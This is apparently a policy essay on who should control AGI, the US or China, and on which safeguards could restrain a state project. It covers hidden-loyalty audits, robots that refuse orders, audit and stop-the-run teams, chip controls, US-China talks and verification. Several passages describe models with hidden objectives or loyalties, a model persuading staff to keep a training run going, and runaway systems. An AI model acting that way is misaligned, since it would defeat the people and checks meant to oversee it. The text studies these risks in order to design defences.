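| Military and other misuse | The developer can watch for misuse and ban the user, unless the weights are public | Congress controls the money, but classified work is hard to oversee | Other countries can retaliate, but only if they can identify the attacker |
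| Power concentration | Rivals and the government can resist a company head, unless they depend on the company's AI | Voters can replace the president, if elections stay fair | Senior officials and officers can remove the leader, if they can organise secretly |
| Loss of control | Staff and outside testers can raise the alarm, but the company head may ignore them | Independent inspectors can halt the project, if Congress creates them | Leaders can order a shutdown quickly, if the warning reaches them |

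Private American control looks safest against surveillance and concentration of power, mainly because a company has no police or army and its rivals have similar models. It looks weaker against the risk of losing control of AI, because competition encourages companies to rush and no outsider can reliably order them to stop. A US government project might handle that risk better if it had independent inspectors, but it would put AGI and the army under the same president.

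American checks can also be slow. From 2001 the National Security Agency secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and from 2006 a secret court approved the programme. The public learned of it in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden gave documents to journalists. In May 2015 an appeals court found the programme unlawful, and Congress voted to end it the following month. The checks took about 14 years to work, and they depended on a man who broke the law and fled the country. A similar delay with AGI could be far more harmful, because a president might use the system to weaken the courts and Congress before they acted. Still, an American court eventually ruled against the country's largest spy agency, and no Chinese court has done anything comparable.

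### Would a Chinese government AGI be worse than an American one?

People who want the United States to win the race to AGI often assume that an American government AGI would be better for the world than a Chinese one. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss the dangers of AI, Tomás B. (2025) asked why life in a world shaped by one government's AGI should be better than life under the other's. Tomás B. is a citizen of neither country. The question assumes that each government could make AGI serve its national interest, which nobody yet knows how to do.

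In the most popular answer, Erich Grunewald argued that the world would be less likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions in China, and that voters, courts, journalists and non-profit groups could restrain an American project. Another commenter replied that top laboratories publish little in either country. That is partly true of their research, but outsiders know a great deal about the Anthropic dispute because an American company could sue the government and publish its arguments.

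A commenter called sanyer made the more fundamental objection that whoever controlled a system far more capable than people would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, so the checks that make America a democracy might not survive. Someone suggested that such a system could follow the preferences of the whole population, which might be more democratic than current elections. Sanyer thought its creators were much more likely to make it serve themselves. This objection weakens the case for America but gives no reason to prefer China. How much it weakens the case depends on how quickly somebody could gain that advantage, because a court ruling or an election can help only if it comes first.

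The value of being able to change rulers also depends on timing. Jackson Wagner argued that American politics could change direction within a few years if AGI upset people's lives, because the country holds regular elections. Afterimage, a commenter from outside the US, distrusted both countries' current leaders and thought the best argument for America was that Trump would be gone in under four years. That argument is much weaker if a decisive AGI arrives before the next president takes office in January 2029.

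China has changed course without elections, but opponents of Mao's economic policies had to wait for him to die. AI could make it harder to change policy even after a leader's death.

Even if AGI took away most people's economic leverage, Americans could still vote for a government that promised them a share of the wealth, as long as their votes counted, whereas Chinese citizens would have to rely on the Chinese Communist Party's goodwill. Some people think the party would share the wealth from AGI more fairly. One commenter in the thread pointed to decades of rising inequality in the United States and expected American billionaires to keep most of the gains. Wagner replied that Xi has spoken against "welfarism" and has preferred investing in industry to giving households more money.

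Wagner also thought China had far fewer people working on how to control a very capable system. Mitchell Porter answered that a 2024 Concordia AI report counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and 11 main research groups. Those figures show that the field exists in China, but they give little evidence of whether the people running a government project would listen to its researchers.

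Another argument for an American lead concerns moral progress. Some people who think mainly about the very long term worry that the party would stop society from discovering its own moral mistakes, though they accept that most people might live comfortably in a future it controlled. Campaigners against slavery and for women's rights began as unpopular minorities and won partly because they could argue in public. A completely secure government might allow more criticism than the party does now, although past dictatorships have rarely relaxed much once they felt safe. The worry is about the party's system rather than Chinese values, since Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture, became a liberal democracy.

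One reply to the argument from moral progress is that the Chinese Communist Party's beliefs have already changed several times and could change again once AGI makes China rich. Another is that America might not stay pluralistic either, if a few company owners controlled the systems everyone else depended on. The argument matters most if AGI leads to lock-in, because otherwise later generations could correct a bad start in either country.

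China's defenders have a stronger case on foreign policy. The United States helped overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, invaded Iraq in 2003 and has hundreds of military bases abroad. China has one acknowledged naval base overseas, in Djibouti, and a single defence treaty, with North Korea. On this view, Beijing would use AGI mainly to secure its own rule, and people in distant countries would have less to fear from it than from a government that sees spreading its values as a duty.

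However, China's record may reflect weakness as much as restraint. A country's behaviour before it becomes powerful is a poor guide to what it will do afterwards. The United States had a small army and few overseas ambitions in the early 1890s, yet by 1899 it had taken the Philippines from Spain and was fighting Filipinos who wanted independence. China has not always been restrained, either. It fought American-led forces in Korea, went to war with India in 1962 and invaded Vietnam in 1979, and under Mao it supported communist rebels across South-East Asia. It also refuses to rule out using force against Taiwan.

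American checks on power also protect foreigners less than they protect Americans. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, and the surveillance limit that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon covered only Americans. The Chinese Communist Party is still clearly the greater danger to a Uyghur in Xinjiang or a voter in Taiwan, but someone in Nigeria or Brazil has more reason to be unsure which country's AI is the greater threat.

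Grunewald also doubted that the choice would often be simply between an American AGI and a Chinese one. He thought a more realistic choice was between China getting AGI six to twelve months after the United States and getting it three to six months after. Both governments end up with AGI in either case, and a policy that lengthens the American lead helps only if Washington uses the extra months well.

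## Which safeguards could work when the state is in charge?

The Chinese party-state can rewrite a law, dismiss an inspector and arrest an engineer who complains, so a safeguard that would restrain a company may not restrain a project it runs itself. Most published proposals were written with the United States in mind. Forethought designed its proposals for democracies, although it thinks many of the principles apply elsewhere. It also accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards.

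### Auditing a model for hidden loyalties

A model with a hidden loyalty could obey a company founder's secret command and still pass ordinary tests. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to see the weights, the training data, the training code and the record of who changed that code. After training, the developer would take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could then use the fingerprint to check that the model in a drone was the one the auditors had approved.

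Some evidence suggests that audits can work. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. But the teams knew there was something to find, and a spy agency could probably hide a loyalty in a model more carefully.

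A Chinese leader would have good reason to order audits for hidden loyalties in the army's AI, because an engineer who secretly controlled it would threaten him before anyone else. But he would also choose the auditors, and they would have no hidden loyalty to report if the model had been openly trained to put his orders first.

Foreigners can inspect Chinese models too, as long as developers publish the weights. But they would lack the training data and code, and they couldn't check a version that the army had retrained in secret.

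### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Forethought also wants developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Much then depends on how easily the ruler can change the law. China's constitution used to limit the president to two five-year terms, but on 11 March 2018 the legislature abolished the limit by 2,958 votes to two. A machine trained to uphold the constitution would have opposed a third term for Xi one day and accepted it the next. (His more powerful post as party leader never had a limit.)

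People also ought to refuse some legal orders. The order to march that Xu Qinxian rejected in May 1989 probably had a legal basis, since the constitution let the government impose martial law in parts of Beijing. A robot trained to refuse only illegal orders would therefore probably have obeyed it.

Developers could instead train robots to refuse particular acts, such as firing on unarmed people or detaining members of the party's Central Committee on their way to a meeting. Generals would object that a robot might misjudge a situation in a war and refuse a legitimate order. The leader could also have engineers retrain the robots, but he would have to do it before he needed them. Retraining would change the fingerprints, so his colleagues might get a warning if several institutions held copies of the originals. Forethought thinks even removable safeguards are useful, because many people would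 seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity.

### Sharing access

Forethought would share different AI abilities with different groups so that no small group has sole use of the best model. Most people could have a model that gives good strategic advice, while hacking tools would go first to those who protect important systems. Several government bodies would oversee weapons development. The army would buy AI from more than one developer, and no single person could command enough robots to carry out a coup.

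China already has part of this arrangement, though it didn't plan it. As long as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their best models, a small group in Beijing has no model much better than the ones a provincial government can download. That protection would disappear if the state started keeping the best models for itself.

The party has long divided control over dangerous weapons. For decades China stored most of its nuclear warheads at a central base, away from the missiles, which made it very hard for a missile commander to launch a nuclear strike without permission. Army units also have a political commissar alongside the commander. A similar division of control over military AI would suit the leadership, but it would restrain only subordinates, because commanders and commissars both ultimately answer to Xi, who chairs the commission that runs the army.

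### Audit and risk teams inside a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes two watchdogs inside a US government AGI project, in addition to its expert board. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. It might have its own inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A separate risk team would only estimate the chance of a catastrophe, not manage the project, because people who have to decide whether a risk is worth taking are tempted to understate it.

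The risk team would report before training began, after its main stage, and before the project used the model for its own research. At each checkpoint, the engineers would have to show the board that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree.

Any engineer, however junior, could stop a training run immediately. The request would go to a designated colleague who had no contact with the model, so the model couldn't persuade that person to let the run continue. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the pause to the watchdogs, and the board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

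These proposals are meant to help warnings reach the top. They could appeal to a Chinese leader because most of them give him information without reducing his power. In 1959, American officials built a system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Beijing could build a similar system for AI incidents.

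Getting people to use it would be harder. Toyota's cord works only if workers don't suffer for pulling it, and an engineer who stopped Xi's most important project over a false alarm might reasonably expect to be punished. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that staff sometimes face retaliation even in American agencies that forbid it, and suggests letting a representative speak for an anonymous engineer. In a small project, though, managers could probably guess who had complained.

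The board's veto would be even weaker, because China's legislature, unlike Congress, could hardly protect a board that the country's leader wanted to dismiss. The plan also largely leaves out concentration of power. Its suggested responses to a coup attempt by people inside the project include an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but neither would help if the plotter commanded the army.

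### Bostrom's international shareholders

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that private companies rather than governments develop AGI, and that people and governments all over the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. China could own part of an American AGI company, perhaps up to 20%, and would then have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

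Bostrom argues that world share ownership would be fairer than an American state project, because only 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and close to 1 if one person has everything. A US state project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal say in it. He estimates that world share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92.

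That is a small difference, and share ownership is a poor measure of control. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Founders who held 1% of the shares, all in the top class, would cast 91% of the votes if everyone else held single-vote shares. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely spread too, but founders would have to agree to that.

A government might be tempted to seize such a valuable company. Bostrom suggests several ways to discourage it:

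- Leaders could promise publicly, and in treaties, to respect the company's property.
- The company could keep some data centres and copies of its weights abroad, so that no government could seize everything.
- Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares and want to protect them.
- Foreign governments could hold digital keys, and the data centres would run only while enough of them sent regular signals.

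If nine countries each held a key and the data centres needed signals from four of them to keep running, any six countries, but no fewer, could shut the data centres down by withholding their signals.

A state could use its police against all of these protections. It could order engineers to disable the key system and bar them from leaving the country until they did. Keeping copies of the weights in several countries would also give thieves more places to steal them from. And a government can take control of much of what matters about a company without owning any of it, as the US government did when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

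Bostrom says any technically capable country could host such a company, but his plan depends on strong property rights, and China's are weak when the party's interests are at stake. Powerful shareholders may not protect a company there either, and in the case of Jack Ma's Ant Group, they may have made it less safe. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2021 that Ant's investors included people linked to political families that might challenge Xi, and that this was one reason he stopped its share offering.

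Bostrom also concedes that rivals such as China might build their own AGI even if they owned shares in an American one. The plan might still make them hurry less. That would help, but it would not restrain a Chinese state project once it existed.

### Who could hold a check in China?

Several Chinese institutions have some ability to obstruct or inspect an AGI project.

| Who | What they could do | Main weakness |
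|---|---|---|
| Rival security agencies | Test the models that the others rely on | Their leaders all depend on Xi for their jobs |
| Provinces | Delay land, power and permits for data centres | Beijing appoints their leaders, and since 2018 they have had no command over the paramilitary police |
| The party's discipline commission | Question and detain officials, including senior ones | It enforces loyalty to the leadership |
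| Competing developers | Inspect each other's models | A merger would end their independence |

The discipline commission looks the most useful on paper. Its inspectors work inside ministries and large state companies but don't report to the managers they watch. The party's discipline system punished 889,000 people in 2024. With enough AI specialists, the commission could do much of the internal audit team's work and might well catch a laboratory director who had trained a model to obey him. But if an engineer refused an order from Xi, the commission would treat the engineer as the offender.

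A Chinese leader therefore has his own reasons to want checks on everyone below him. His colleagues have reasons to want a check on him too, but it is dangerous to say so. Party leaders have imposed such a check once, after Mao died, when elders who had suffered under him introduced term limits and tried to make important decisions collectively. Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao both left the presidency after two terms, and the limit lasted until Xi had enough power to remove it.

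The best time to adopt a rule that binds the leader's use of AI may be just after a change of leader, when nobody is dominant yet and every senior official has reason to fear whoever wins. Forethought argues similarly that powerful people in general should want protections against coups while they don't know who will be able to stage one. The rule would have to come before the leader automated his guards, because after that his colleagues might have no way to enforce it.

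### Denying compute

Foreign governments can make it harder to build AGI in China, though they can't appoint inspectors there. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That week, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent chips they aren't allowed to import.

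Bessent thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls limit how many frontier models China can train. They do much less to limit surveillance, which needs far less compute. At the invented prices used earlier for a city of 10 million, a language model could read every message in China for under $800 million a year.

Chip controls might also push Beijing to centralise AI development. Suppose that training a frontier model takes 100,000 chips and that six Chinese developers have 100,000 each, so all six can compete. If controls had limited the total to 150,000, split evenly, each developer would have 25,000 and none could train a frontier model alone. The state could pool the chips to train one, as it does in *AI 2027*. The controls would have slowed China down, but they would also have removed the competition between developers, which is one of the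 few checks the country has.

Four years of chip controls haven't led to a merger, and Beijing has itself discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips. China's leaders might react differently if they came to believe AGI was close. But selling China more chips wouldn't rule out a merger either, and it would make a merged project more powerful.

### Where the US-China talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks have since become part of President Trump's trade diplomacy. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and expect to meet again in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

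In September Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. The Americans kept chip controls out of that discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry then described the meeting as the two countries' first dialogue on AI within their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

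Both governments announced an agreement within days. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, in which they promise a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. China said in its statement that the next exchange would be in November. Bessent said it would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). No public report of the exchange seems to have appeared by early December.

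The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if a runaway Chinese model attacked American computers and Washington took it for an act of war. But in mid-November the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Beijing also doesn't always answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Chinese leaders also can't warn Washington about an accident that officials have hidden from them.

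After the November meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. At one point he said this applied to "any military decisions", and at another only to launching a "major military operation". The narrower wording would leave a lot of room for autonomous weapons. AsiaOne doesn't quote the agreement or any Chinese official confirming it.

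Even the broader version would not protect people from their own ruler, because it requires only one human to be involved. A leader who personally directed an army of robots would comply with it.

Stricter limits look unlikely for now. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China says it wants to keep talking to the United States but prefers the United Nations as the main forum (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

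### Verifying a limit

If the two countries agreed to limit AI training, each would want to know whether the other was cheating. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no such physical trace, because the same chips can do permitted or forbidden work. A cluster of 100,000 advanced AI chips draws more than 100 megawatts, so satellites and electricity records could help locate it, but they couldn't show what it was computing.

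One solution is to build the limits into the chips. Some designs would stop working without a valid licence, and others would prevent people from linking chips into large clusters. A more flexible design could enforce whatever rules the two governments agreed on, and its supporters think they could build a convincing prototype in about 18 months. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a US national laboratory to develop such technology separately from any AGI project, partly so that foreign scientists could take part. Rivals have worked together in this way before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, to try out ways of checking compliance with a treaty that limited the size of such tests.

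Chinese officials would be suspicious of these chips because they fear hardware that a foreign government can switch off, and they have already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors. Controls built into American chips would also miss the large share of China's chips that Huawei and other domestic companies make. Beijing would have to put the same controls in its own chips, and Washington would have to let Chinese experts inspect American ones. Both governments might agree to this if they came to fear losing control of AI more than falling behind the other.

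A treaty of this kind could slow the race and so reduce the risk of accidents and loss of control. It would do much less to prevent surveillance or a leader's seizure of power, because both could rely on models the treaty allowed. Foreign inspectors might be able to count the chips in a Chinese data centre, but Beijing would be very unlikely to let them examine the models its police use.
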